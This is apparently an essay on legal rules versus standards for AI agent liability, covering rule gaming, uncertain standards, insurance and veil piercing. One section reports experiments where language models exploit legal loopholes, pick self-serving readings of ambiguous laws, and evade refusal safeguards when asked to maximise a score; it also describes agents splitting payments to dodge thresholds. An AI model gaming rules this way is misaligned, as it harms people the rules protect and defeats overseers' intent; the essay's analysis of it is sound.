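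Company accounts support the same conclusion. Collins and colleagues (2012), in *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards*, matched large companies using American rules with similar ones using the international standard, from 2007 to 2009. The median company under American rules reported about 3% of its leases as debt, against about 10% under the international standard, although both groups leased to a similar extent. The sample had only 32 companies on each side, and the two groups mostly came from different countries, so other differences between legal systems could explain part of the gap.

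A finance officer can defend a lease at 74% by pointing to the numerical threshold. An officer who claims under a general standard that a company does not really bear the risks of an aircraft must expect auditors, regulators and perhaps a jury to disagree. The general standard deters through that fear, so it works only if somebody checks. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021), in a paper also called *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, model a trade-off in which general principles give investors more relevant information but are harder to enforce, and the case for them weakens when penalties are low. Auditors go through large companies' accounts every year, but nobody does that for a hobbyist's booking agent, and a deployer who doubts that any victim will sue has little reason to fear a general standard.

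The best reason to doubt that precise rules are always gamed more comes from Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002). They asked 253 auditors at one large firm to describe clients' attempts to manipulate earnings, and collected 515 cases. Managers tended to restructure the transaction to fit the accounting standard when it was precise, and to leave the transaction alone and stretch their judgment in accounting for it when the standard was vague. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction in either situation, because it is hard to contradict a manager who has met a precise test or used permitted discretion.

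The two standard-setting bodies ended the argument over leases in 2016 by requiring companies to report nearly all leases longer than a year on their balance sheets. The one-year cutoff is also a bright line, but much less money depends on it, because few airlines, for example, could operate on 12-month leases. Lawmakers who find people gaming a rule can therefore move the line to where gaming it brings little benefit, instead of replacing the rule with a standard.

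### When the agent looks for the gap

Finding a gap in the law used to require a tax adviser or an engineer, and their fees made it not worth looking for gaps in minor rules. An AI agent that could check fifty pages of law before each step could also search those pages for gaps. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a writer who imagines giving an AI all the world's laws and the goal of "maximum profit legally", and who expects it to find new hacks, some of them beyond human understanding.

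The experiments so far concern simpler cases. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models a goal that conflicted with an instruction. In one test, a model had to keep as many gold rings as possible but also comply when a user asked for "some". Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B handed over a single ring in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately, it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one.

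Another test put the model in the role of a tax agent facing an ambiguous law. Suppose a rate applies to anybody who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity", and the client is an unmarried New Yorker who has donated. The rate applies if donating is enough by itself, but not if living in Texas is always necessary. The experimenters swapped the rates in half the examples, so a model that always read the sentence the same way would gain nothing overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 72B were among the models that tended to choose whichever reading paid better. Other models did not, including several trained to reason at length. All of these models are now old. The test also rewarded the model for serving a client, which many human tax advisers would regard as their job.

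Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, asked whether training alone can produce this behaviour. They collected 32 real regulations that institutions had later amended to close loopholes, or to try to, and removed the amendments. A model read each regulation, received a role and a scoring scheme, and wrote a plan. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. A second model simulated the consequences and scored the plan, and training reinforced the highest-scoring plans. After each round, the researchers added a patch against any loophole that had worked.

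The trained model found 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed, and 91% of its strategies matched one of those amendments. Human checkers agreed with the automatic matching in 93 of 100 sampled cases. In an environment based on airline tickets, one plan covered nine of the ten loopholes. It included buying a cheap ticket to a farther city and getting off at the connection.

Since these loopholes are public, the model's training data may have included them. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested 20 invented regulations, then rewrote the same 20 as the laws of fictional worlds. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each search method found.

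| Way of searching | Real regulations | Invented regulations | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, many answers at once | 54 | 44 | 61 |
| Untrained model, prompted again after each patch | 43 | 46 | 51 |
| Untrained model, combining and varying its best answers | 53 | 52 | 59 |
| Model trained on the score | 61 | 52 | 52 |

Training helped with the real regulations but gave no clear advantage on the invented ones, so the untrained model already had much of the skill. One sign that training teaches something general is that, at its best, a model trained on the real regulations scored more than 15 percentage points higher on the invented sets than models trained directly on them.

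Safeguards worked poorly. Models often refused when asked outright for loopholes, but almost never when asked for the best score. When the trained model reviewed its own strategies, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring scheme by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but hardly reduced the total number. In five environments the experimenters continued for 100 rounds, and new loopholes kept appearing, often the old trick reworded to comply with the latest patch. The lease board's thirteen pronouncements look like a slower version of the same process.

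The results are evidence that a system rewarded for a score will find lawful ways around a rule without anyone intending it. They do not measure how often current agents do so. The simulator reduced each institution to a short list of actions and a formula, and no model faced a court, an angry customer or a lawyer who might advise against the plan. *LegalSim* (2025), which simulated litigation between agents, found legal strategies that exploited gaps in procedure to cause the other side delay and expense, but it has similar limits.

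Written conditions that a computer checks work much like a scoring scheme. *Superintelligence and Law* points out that AI agents repeatedly game measurements by finding shortcuts that seem to meet a goal but don't. An agent with this tendency might satisfy a law's conditions while harming the people those conditions are meant to protect.

Lawmakers may also have less time to react than the Japanese treasury had. Japanese companies took up to 18 months to respond to a new threshold, and each needed its own advisers. Thousands of deployers may run the same model, so if one copy finds a gap, the others can probably use it too.

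An agent can game a bright-line rule even when its deployer doesn't intend it to. If the agent splits a $600 purchase into two without being told to, the deployer has still met the condition. A court that checks only the conditions would protect the deployer, while a court applying reasonable care could ask why nobody had noticed the pattern in the logs. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues suggest that legislators could run a model like theirs on a draft before enacting it. In the pharmaceutical environment, the process generated patches in the same order as the real reforms of 2003 and 2013, then reached proposals that Congress has debated but not passed.

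### Some gaming is cheap

Gaming a rule may do less damage than obeying it would cost. Reynaert and Sallee found that European car buyers gained from false emission ratings, because gaming was cheaper for manufacturers than building better engines and they passed on part of the saving through lower prices. Some buyers trusted the ratings and chose the wrong car, but their loss was about a tenth of the gain over much of the range the study examined. In Japan, corporate groups split into smaller companies to qualify for small-business tax breaks. Onji estimated that this cost the treasury 22 billion yen (about $152 million) in 1990, or 3.4% of all the revenue lost through those tax breaks. Many groups had merely put their transport division into a separate company.

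Whether this is reassuring for agents depends on who bears the harm. The car buyers paid less, while everybody else got the extra carbon dioxide. Someone who rents a booking agent would also save money if its deployer replaced human approval with a box to tick at sign-up, but strangers, such as the person at the top of the gym's waitlist, would bear the risk. Gaming does little harm when it concerns paperwork or a tenth of a mile per gallon. But liability conditions usually exist to protect people outside the bargain, so the savings of deployers and users are a poor measure of the result.

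### Gaming a general standard

Companies can also meet a vague duty with paperwork. The sociologist Lauren Edelman (1992) studied how American employers responded to civil-rights law, which banned discrimination but gave little detail on how to comply. Many created equal-opportunity offices and written grievance procedures, which showed good faith whether or not hiring changed. Her later work found that judges came to treat such structures as evidence of fair treatment. A deployer under a duty of reasonable care could do the same with risk assessments and monitoring policies that nobody follows. Language models can now produce such documents with almost no human effort, so courts should treat them as weaker evidence of reasonable care than before.

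Deployers can also use contracts to avoid liability. Their terms can require the user to supervise every action, even though they sell the agent so that the user does not have to. Terms can also send disputes to private arbitration and prohibit class actions, and the US Supreme Court allowed this combination in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). A claim for $30 is then rarely worth bringing. These terms bind the customer who accepts them but not a stranger whom the agent harms, so they weaken the standard mainly for users.

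Where the law depends on professional judgment, a company can also shop for the judgment it wants. Before its collapse in 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers borrowed against securities at the end of each quarter but accounted for the loans as sales, which required a lawyer's opinion that they were sales. According to the examiner in its bankruptcy, no American law firm would give one, so Lehman obtained an opinion under English law from a London firm and passed the transactions through its British subsidiary. The transactions removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet in the second quarter of 2008.

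Gaming a standard is riskier than gaming a rule, however, because a rule gives certainty to those who game it as well as to everyone else. Lehman's legal opinion did not prevent years of litigation over whether its accounts were misleading, whereas a company with a 74% lease had complied with the rule.

### Clauses against avoidance, and surprise checks

Lawmakers can take some of that certainty away. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a separate statute makes it a crime to break up deposits to avoid the report. The threshold is still clear for ordinary customers. Tax law has broader clauses of this kind. Under the American economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010, a transaction qualifies for its tax benefit only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's position apart from the tax effects and has a substantial purpose other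 than saving tax. The penalty for failing the test is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction.

These clauses depend heavily on purpose, which makes them hard to apply to agents. An agent that splits a payment has no purpose that the law recognises, and its deployer may not know about the split. The ban on breaking up deposits has already run into a related problem. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the government had to prove that defendants knew their conduct was illegal, and Congress amended the statute within the year. A clause for agents would work better if it were based on effects. It could treat linked payments within a week as one payment, whatever the reason for dividing them, and count a confirmation only if the person had seen the specific action and had a practical chance to refuse it.

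The American ban on the kind of software Volkswagen used is defined partly by effect. It covers devices that weaken pollution controls in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet, with a few exceptions, such as protecting the engine from damage. Regulators therefore did not need to foresee the particular software, but manufacturers have argued for years about what the engine exception allows.

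Britain has tried to limit the uncertainty such a clause creates. Its 2013 general anti-abuse rule for taxes applies only to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", and the tax authority must consult an independent panel before using it. Ordinary taxpayers can usually ignore the rule, but it also leaves alone clever schemes that some sensible adviser would defend. A similar test for agents would catch the blanket approval at sign-up. It would probably spare a deployer who asked users to approve a whole shopping list at once, since many sensible people would think that reasonable.

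Surprise checks reduce certainty less, because they leave the condition unchanged and make it harder to fake compliance. The best evidence comes from Gujarat in India, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors typically reported levels just under the legal limit, whatever the true level. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in which auditors for some factories were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a common fund, and knew that somebody might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then polluted less. *LegalSim* proposes that courts similarly add a little randomness to scheduling, so that nobody can plan a long chain of burdensome moves around a known timetable.

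For a deployer who cares only about money, a check deters gaming when:

chance of a check × penalty > saving from gaming

If a deployer saves $30,000 a year by dropping its human reviewer and an inspector checks one deployer in 20, the penalty must exceed $600,000 to deter it. That will not deter a start-up with $20,000 in the bank, which could not pay it. Checking half of all deployers lowers the necessary penalty to $60,000, but that is still three times what the start-up has, so the power to switch off its agents is a stronger threat to such a company than a fine.

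Frequent checks are more practical for software than for factories. An inspector could draw a random sample of an agent's actions and compare the deployer's log with the records of the bank or booking site that received them. A test customer could also place a dummy booking and see whether the agent respects it, as long as nothing marks the booking as a test. Honest deployers would have to keep records that outsiders can check, but they would know exactly what the rule required. An anti-avoidance clause would leave them unsure whether a court might treat a sensible shortcut as evasion.

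## What does it cost not to know the standard in advance?

A deployer who can't tell whether a court would treat a shortcut as evasion may avoid it even when it is sensible. Under a standard like "reasonable care", deployers are similarly unsure how a court would judge almost every safeguard. The break-even sum included what they pay lawyers to reduce that doubt, but not the cost of what they do about the doubt that remains, which can exceed the legal fees.

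### Too much care or too little

*Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) drops the assumption, common in economic models of liability, that companies know exactly what the law requires. It finds that uncertainty has two opposing effects on how much care companies take. A careless company may escape liability, so it can expect to pay less than the harm it causes, which weakens its incentive to be careful. But a little extra care reduces both accidents and the chance that a court will blame the company, which strengthens that incentive.

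Suppose a company runs an agent that could do 1,000 of harm to a stranger. If the company takes no care, the risk of an accident is 10%. Ordinary care costs 40 and cuts the risk to 4%, while heavy care costs 55 and cuts it to 3%. The expected harm is therefore 100 with no care, 40 with ordinary care and 30 with heavy care. Adding the cost of care gives totals of 100, 80 and 85, so ordinary care is best for society.

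If everybody knows that courts require only ordinary care, the company takes it, at a cost of 40. Taking no care would cost 100 in expected damages, and heavy care would cost 55. Now suppose that judges are strict but hard to predict. After an accident, they would always hold the company liable if it took no care, half the time if it took ordinary care, and never if it took heavy care. Ordinary care now costs the company 40 plus half of the expected harm of 40, or 60. Heavy care still costs 55, so the company chooses it and spends an extra 15 to prevent only 10 of expected harm.

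If judges are lenient or victims rarely sue, the same uncertainty leads the company to take too little care rather than too much. Suppose the chance of liability is 30% with no care, 10% with ordinary care and 0% with greater care. Taking no care then costs the company 30 and ordinary care costs 44, so it takes no care.

| Cost to the company, except in the top row | No care | Ordinary care | Heavy care | Choice |
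|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to society | 100 | 80 | 85 | Ordinary is best |
| Clear line at ordinary care | 100 | 40 | 55 | Ordinary |
| Strict, unpredictable courts | 100 | 60 | 55 | Heavy |
| Lenient, unpredictable courts | 30 | 44 | 55 | None |
| Lenient courts, damages doubled | 60 | 48 | 55 | Ordinary |
| Lenient courts, damages multiplied by ten | 300 | 80 | 55 | Heavy |

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, an earlier working paper, derive a general condition. Let x measure how risky the company's conduct is, L(x) the expected harm, and F(x) the chance that a court holds the company liable. L′ and F′ are the rates at which harm and the chance of liability rise with risk. At the level of risk that is best for society, x*, the company will take too much care if

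F′(x*) × L(x*) > [1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*)

The left side is what the company saves because a little more care makes a court less likely to hold it liable. The right side is the harm that this extra care prevents but that the company would not have paid for. When the right side is larger, the company takes too little care.

Companies may therefore lean one way even if courts are as likely to ask for too much care as too little. They are most likely to take too little care where the ideal precautions would remove almost all the risk, because extra care could then save them little in damages. Andrew's case is probably of this kind. An agent that checked whose booking it was changing would almost never cancel a stranger's place, so a vague standard gives its deployer little reason to add the check. Tests of agents that hack remain dangerous even after sensible precautions, so the incentive to take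 extra care should be stronger there. Companies that dislike risk also take more care than the condition predicts.

### Repairing the damage through damages

Economists have long suggested multiplying penalties to make up for offenders who escape. If a company is liable one time in ten, it should pay ten times the harm. In the example with lenient courts, that multiplier moves the company from no care to heavy care, as the last row of the table shows. Doubling the damages would have been enough, since anything from about 1.6 to 3.7 times the harm would work. With the strict courts, damages would have to fall to between half and three-quarters of the harm. A judge who doesn't know how often other judges find liability can't choose the right multiplier.

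A more promising rule charges a negligent company only for the extra harm that its negligence caused. FindLaw's account of legal error likewise distinguishes injurers who pay for every accident from those who pay only for accidents that proper care would have prevented. Under the strict courts, half the judges demand heavy care. Before those judges, a company that took ordinary care would owe only 10, the difference between its expected harm of 40 and the 30 that heavy care would have left. Ordinary care then costs 45 in total, compared with 55 for heavy care. Calfee and Craswell show that this rule removes the incentive to take too much care, though a company that expects to escape liability will still take too little.

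Courts already have something close to this. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" doctrine from medical cases, in which a court multiplies the patient's loss by the probability that the doctor's mistake caused it. A company that took no care when the law required ordinary care ran a 10% risk instead of 4%. Ordinary care would have prevented six in ten of its accidents, so each victim would receive 600 of the 1,000 they lost. Victims whose accidents would have happened anyway would receive 600 too much, and the others would receive 400 too little.

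Under strict liability with no test of "defect", a company doesn't have to guess the standard. It pays for all the harm it does, so its costs are the same as society's (100, 80 and 85), and it will choose ordinary care without anyone having to define it.

### What people do with vague instructions

This model assumes that a company calculates how to respond. Real people may respond differently to a vague instruction, and several experiments have tried to find out how.

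Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, compared precise legal rules with open standards. The two forms produced similar compliance when participants knew nothing about how others behaved, but differed once participants learned what was normal. Learning that others disobeyed had a much larger effect than learning that they obeyed. In a second study, the wording also mattered when participants had something to gain. So a vague duty may work well enough until people have a reason to bend it or learn that others are bending it.

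Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, found a larger effect of vagueness on its own. In experiments with 3,226 American online workers, whose pay depended on their choices, ambiguity substantially reduced compliance. Seeing somebody else bend a rule also reduced it, while seeing somebody follow the rule had no effect. Ambiguity and seeing a rule bent had no more effect together than either had alone, which suggests that most people comply until they have an excuse not to, and that one excuse is enough. Participants also disapproved less of bending an ambiguous rule.

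Both studies tested small decisions that individuals made without a lawyer, and no stranger was injured. The results still give reason to worry about hobbyists like Andrew, who decide alone and read online about other people's agents running all night without supervision. They are less relevant to a company with a compliance department.

People can also learn from precise instructions. In *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017) asked participants to edit a document. The instructions were either general or detailed, mentioned good faith or did not, and came with or without a review of the finished work, which made eight groups. Detailed instructions improved performance, although Boussalis and colleagues had expected detail combined with monitoring to make people do little beyond what they were told. The instructions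 helped because people need guidance when they edit, and they surely need it when they set up an agent too. A florist who reads "take reasonable care" learns nothing about logs or spending limits, but would at least learn from a page of specific conditions that these settings exist. Nobody in the experiment could lose a lawsuit, so it measured the value of instructions but not the effect of fearing liability.

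### What doctors do

Medicine offers evidence from real decisions with money at stake. American doctors work under a negligence standard, and states have changed the surrounding law at different times, so researchers can compare states.

Malpractice courts look unpredictable. Kessler, in *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, cites research showing that only 1 in 15 patients injured by negligence received compensation, while five-sixths of the compensated cases showed no evidence of negligence. Claims took about four years to resolve. On Craswell and Calfee's account, doctors could respond to this unpredictability with "defensive medicine", ordering tests and treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

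Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied nearly all elderly patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme, who were hospitalized with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. They compared trends in states that had limited malpractice liability with those in states that had not. Direct limits, such as caps on damages, cut hospital spending on these patients by 5% to 9%, with no substantial change in deaths or complications. The extra treatment induced by liability pressure cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

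Later work has weakened this result. The Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine, Revisited* reports that in nine states that adopted damage caps between 2002 and 2005, Medicare hospital spending did not change significantly, while spending on physician-directed services rose by 4% to 5%. The 1980s caps still seem to reduce spending under the original controls, but the drop shrinks to near zero with additional controls. One explanation for the rise is that fear of lawsuits had also kept doctors away from risky procedures and risky patients. If so, liability can discourage both useful activity and wasteful tests, and total spending reflects only the net effect.

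Caps change how much a doctor may have to pay without making it any clearer what a careful doctor does, so these studies bear only indirectly on vagueness. Michael Frakes found a better test in states that stopped judging doctors by local customs and adopted a national standard. Using hospital records from 1977 to 2005, Frakes (2013) found that the switch closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a state's rates of various treatments and the national rates. Rates rose in states that had been below the national average and fell in states that had been above it. Patients' health did not measurably change. In *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, Frakes (2015) found that surgery rates in counties converged in the same way, and more strongly in rural counties.

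Frakes and Jena think damage caps seem to matter so little for the quality of care because American law mostly holds doctors to what other doctors do. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't change that standard. Doctors seem to respond more when the law changes the standard itself.

The standard that changed how those doctors practised was a standard in form but worked like a rule, because a hospital can look up what doctors do nationally, in journals and treatment figures, long before anyone sues. Deployers of agents have nothing similar to look up yet. If courts or an agency gave them a reference point, the medical evidence suggests that many would move towards it, whether or not it was wise.

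Defensive medicine also depends on who pays for the extra care. Patients and doctors bear little of the cost of a precautionary scan because health insurance covers it, and Kessler doubts that defensive medicine would be an important social problem without that coverage. A deployer usually pays for its own safeguards, which should hold down waste. Permission requests are a large exception, because they take up the user's time and the deployer spends almost nothing on them. A deployer worried about liability could have its agent ask forty times a day, and users would soon approve everything without reading it. Such requests would be a form of defensive medicine for agents and might leave strangers no safer.

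### Insurers back away, and some come in

Insurers have to put a price on the same uncertainty, with few past claims about agents to go by.

Some insurers have responded with exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies, the basic cover that most businesses buy, that exclude harm arising from generative AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Berkley's proposed wording applied to any actual or alleged use of AI, while AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. An exclusion like Berkley's is a broad bright-line rule. A plumber whose booking assistant wipes a customer's files might have no cover, however careful the plumber was.

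Other insurers see the vagueness of the law as an opportunity, because customers who can't learn from a court what care means can learn it from their policy. Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began in 2025 to sell cover for AI tools that perform worse than they did when Armilla assessed them. A policy might pay if a chatbot's rate of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched the same year, wrote its own safety standard for agents and offers insurance to companies whose agents pass its tests.

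Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, had predicted much of this. They argued that insurance would let firms too small to bear their own losses take on uncertain AI projects, and that premiums tied to safety standards would reward careful firms. They also saw the main obstacle, which is that many products run on a handful of models, so one fault could cause losses across many of them at once. An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses together. One rule can be useful to thousands of deployers because their agents are similar, but that similarity also makes the deployers hard to insure.

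Even where insurance exists, its test is narrower than a court's. Cover under a policy like Armilla's depends on whether the agent's performance fell, but a deployer could be careless even if performance stayed at 95%. For example, an agent that behaves exactly as it did at assessment can still cancel a stranger's booking.

### Pushing the doubt down the chain

Companies that can't insure a risk often try to shift it to someone else by contract. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms capped its liability to a user at the greater of $100 or a year's fees, and asked business users to reimburse it for claims arising from their use. The contract-analysis firm TermScout found in 2025 that 88% of the AI vendors it examined capped their liability and only 17% promised their product complied with regulations.

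Suppose a start-up pays a developer $3,000 a year for a model, and an agent built on it causes a data leak that costs strangers $2 million. If the developer's liability to the start-up is capped at one year's fees, the start-up can recover at most 0.15% of the loss from the developer. The strangers can still sue the developer directly, but the developer may then be able to claim the money back from the start-up. If the start-up has only $20,000, that claim is nearly worthless, and it probably doesn't help the strangers much either.

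Calfee and Craswell's model suggests a subtler problem. If a deployer can avoid liability by showing that the victim was also careless, its defense doesn't depend on its own conduct. That weakens its incentive to take care, and nothing offsets the effect. Terms that make users responsible for supervising every action have much the same effect on claims by users. Herbosch would hold users responsible only as far as they could understand the risk, which would put more responsibility on a doctor who knows a tool's error rate than on someone booking a gym class.

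### The same doubt at different sizes

The $4,000 of legal advice in the break-even example is a tenth of the income of a business that earns $40,000 a year from its agents, but a negligible expense for OpenAI. Small deployers that fear a lawsuit may give up on using agents, as Kaplow expected of people with little to gain. Others go ahead because they have little to lose. If the company in the care example has only 300 in assets, its expected loss from taking no care is at most 30, even under a perfectly clear line, so it takes none. Owners who rely on a company to limit their liability face further uncertainty, because it is hard to predict whether a court will pierce the corporate veil.

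Large laboratories can better afford this uncertainty. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both considered using investors' money to settle claims. That cover is at most a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle one copyright case, so even the largest developers carry much of the risk themselves. But they also have a legal advantage. The law professor Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that a party that is often in court can settle the cases it would lose and fight the ones likely to set a helpful precedent. Over time, a laboratory can influence what "reasonable" means in a way that a one-time defendant, such as a florist, cannot.

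Too much caution at the laboratories would also hurt people outside them. Herbosch points out that early versions of an AI system can later benefit people who never bought it, and that the developer can't charge for those benefits. A developer that fears liability may then hold back a system that society would want. That argument is easier to accept for a medical tool than for a test that lets agents reach the internet. The events of July 2026 hardly suggest that uncertainty about the standard had made OpenAI too careful.

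### The case for leaving some doubt

Some scholars think a little legal vagueness is good for people. In *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) start from the fact that a common standard treats different companies alike. Every company does only what the standard requires, including those that could cheaply do more.

In the care example, suppose a large laboratory can take heavy care for 45 instead of 55 because it already employs the engineers. Heavy care by the laboratory is then best for society, with a total cost of 75 against 80 for ordinary care. Under a clear rule that requires only ordinary care, the laboratory spends 40 and does no more. Now suppose courts would hold a company liable in a quarter of accidents if it took ordinary care, and in none if it took heavy care. Ordinary care then costs every company 50, including expected liability. The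 laboratory chooses heavy care at 45, while the typical company still chooses ordinary care because heavy care would cost it 55. Both choices are best for society. A legislature could have achieved this with two separate rules, but it would have had to know each company's costs, while the uncertain standard gets the same result without that information.

Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci add that people guess what the law requires partly from their own circumstances. A laboratory that can easily isolate its agents will assume that reasonable developers do so, and will fear that courts agree. A deployer that finds isolation expensive will assume that courts expect less. As a result, each takes a level of care closer to what suits its own circumstances than it would if it knew the single legal standard.

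Vagueness can also discourage people from arranging their affairs around the law. In *Behind the Veil of Legal Uncertainty*, Feldman and Lifshitz (2011) asked a representative panel of Israelis how they would hire workers when avoiding the status of employer brought legal benefits. When the benefits were uncertain, respondents said the benefits affected their own choice less, but they still expected other people to pursue them, so their answers about themselves may not have been honest. Feldman and Lifshitz acknowledge that uncertainty can increase litigation and burden some parties more than others. A deployer deciding whether to split an agent into three to avoid an insurance threshold is in a similar position, and a vague threshold would make the split less attractive.

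These arguments depend on how much doubt there is about the standard. In the laboratory example, the sorting works only if courts would blame a company with ordinary care in between 12.5% and 37.5% of accidents. Below that range the laboratory stops at ordinary care, and above it the typical company overspends. Guessing from one's own circumstances also works only when people differ in their costs. Andrew left his agent unsupervised because he didn't know what it might do, not because supervision was expensive for him. A hobbyist who assumes that other careful hobbyists are equally unaware will conclude that the law requires very little. And in Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's model, strict liability gives every company the right incentive even when there is no doubt about the standard, though the model leaves out how much of an activity people undertake.

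Defenders of standards reply that doubt about the standard shrinks anyway, as courts decide cases, agencies publish advice, and companies copy one another, until careful deployers can look up what is expected of them, as doctors do. This has begun with the Australian Signals Directorate's advice on human approval and with insurers' tests, which now give some deployers a checklist. For common actions such as payments and booking changes, a few more years might reduce the doubt to a level that does more good than harm.

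Courts will take longer to clarify the standard where few companies face the question and the technology keeps changing, as with tests of frontier models. Defendants who can't predict how a court will rule also have a strong reason to settle, and those with more money can more easily afford to. A settlement spares the defendant that uncertainty but sets no precedent, so the standard stays unclear for everyone else.

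## How do courts decide when a company's owners must pay?

Defenders of standards expect them to become more predictable as courts decide more cases. Veil piercing, in which a court makes owners pay their company's debts, is a good test of this claim because American judges have practiced it for more than a century with little interference from legislatures. The doctrine also determines whether the owners of a start-up with $20,000 in the bank must pay for $2 million of harm it causes.

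### What a judge looks for

Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, reviews the good reasons for limited liability. People invest more readily in a risky business if they won't lose their homes when it fails. Buyers on a stock exchange also don't need to know how rich the other shareholders are, as they would if creditors could demand the whole debt from whoever had money. The disadvantage falls on creditors. A bank can charge more interest or ask the owner for a guarantee, but a pedestrian hit by a company's van has no chance to bargain with the company beforehand.

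Oh (2010), in *Veil-Piercing*, sets out the most common American test. The victim must show that the owner controlled the company completely, used that control to commit a fraud, wrong or injustice, and caused the loss by doing so. (Complete control would be an odd thing to look for in the companies run by AI agents that Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*, propose.)

Judges look for several signs when deciding whether owners must pay. The owner may have paid private bills from the company's account, or started the company with far too little money for the risks it ran. The company may have held no meetings and kept no records. The owner may have misled somebody about who would pay. No single sign is decisive, and one California court listed 20 factors for judges to weigh. An owner who empties the company's account leaves less for its victims, but some factors, such as missed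 annual meetings, have little to do with harm.

In 1926 Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, complained that this area of law was "enveloped in the mists of metaphor". When judges pierce the corporate veil and make an owner pay, they still call the company the owner's "alter ego" or "dummy", which states the conclusion without giving a reason.

### Ten taxi companies

In 1962 a New York taxi hit John Walkovszky and severely injured him. The cab belonged to Seon Cab Corporation, one of ten companies in which William Carlton held shares. Each company owned two cabs and apparently carried only the $10,000 of insurance per cab that the law required. The cabs seem to have been mortgaged, and a city rule kept creditors from taking the valuable taxi licences. According to the complaint, the ten companies shared their finances, supplies, staff and garage. Walkovszky sued all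 ten companies and Carlton.

In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), five of the seven judges on the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, dismissed the claim against Carlton. Judge Fuld, writing for the majority, distinguished two possible complaints. If the ten companies were really one business, the other nine would have to pay too, but Carlton would not. If Carlton was running the taxis as his personal business and moving his own money in and out of the companies, he would be personally liable. Walkovszky had alleged the first in detail but not the second, so he could hope to collect from twenty mortgaged cabs instead of two, but not from Carlton's other property.

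Thousands of drivers owned a single cab through a company and carried the minimum insurance. Fuld also worried that if thin cover was enough to make Carlton pay, these drivers would have to pay too. He thought the legislature should raise the minimum if $10,000 was too little.

Judge Keating, dissenting, thought Carlton's companies were deliberately underfunded. He argued that the owners had drained the companies' income even though a fleet on the streets 24 hours a day is bound to injure people. In his reading, legislators set the $10,000 insurance minimum for people who could afford no more, and never meant it to protect a fleet whose profits could buy better cover. He proposed holding shareholders who took part in the business liable, unless the company's income could not pay for more insurance or a sound company later fell on hard times.

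Keating cited an earlier case involving a bigger fleet, *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (New York Supreme Court, 1958). The Ackermans, who ran taxis through 150 companies, had replaced insurance with a bond that paid at most $5,000 to one injured person. The judge inferred that they had formed the companies to limit what they would owe after an accident.

In *Walkovszky*, Fuld's majority opinion treated the insurance statute as settling how much money a taxi company needed, while Keating's dissent treated it as a minimum, as courts treat safety statutes in negligence suits. A standard therefore protects less against avoidance than it seems to if judges let a related rule determine what it requires.

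The court allowed Walkovszky to rewrite his complaint, and he now alleged that Carlton and his associates were doing business in their personal capacities. The courts let that version proceed, but the parties settled before any court decided whether Carlton had to pay.

### When the owner did something wrong

An owner can also be liable without a court piercing the corporate veil. Limited liability protects owners from their company's debts, but it does not excuse their own carelessness. The cab driver was liable for his careless driving no matter who owned the cab, and the same is true of a sole owner who drives the company's van. If an owner personally set up a booking agent and left it unsupervised, a court would ask whether the owner had taken reasonable care. The company's capital and records would not matter.

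The same distinction applies when the owner is another company. Under CERCLA, or Superfund, a 1980 federal law on toxic waste, anyone who owned or "operated" a polluting site may have to pay to clean it up. In the US Supreme Court case *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the government wanted CPC International to pay to clean up waste from a chemical plant that had belonged to its defunct subsidiary, Ott. The trial judge held CPC liable because it had chosen Ott's directors, put its own officials in Ott's senior posts, and helped shape Ott's environmental policy. The appeal court held that CPC could be liable only if the government pierced the veil, which the government had failed to do.

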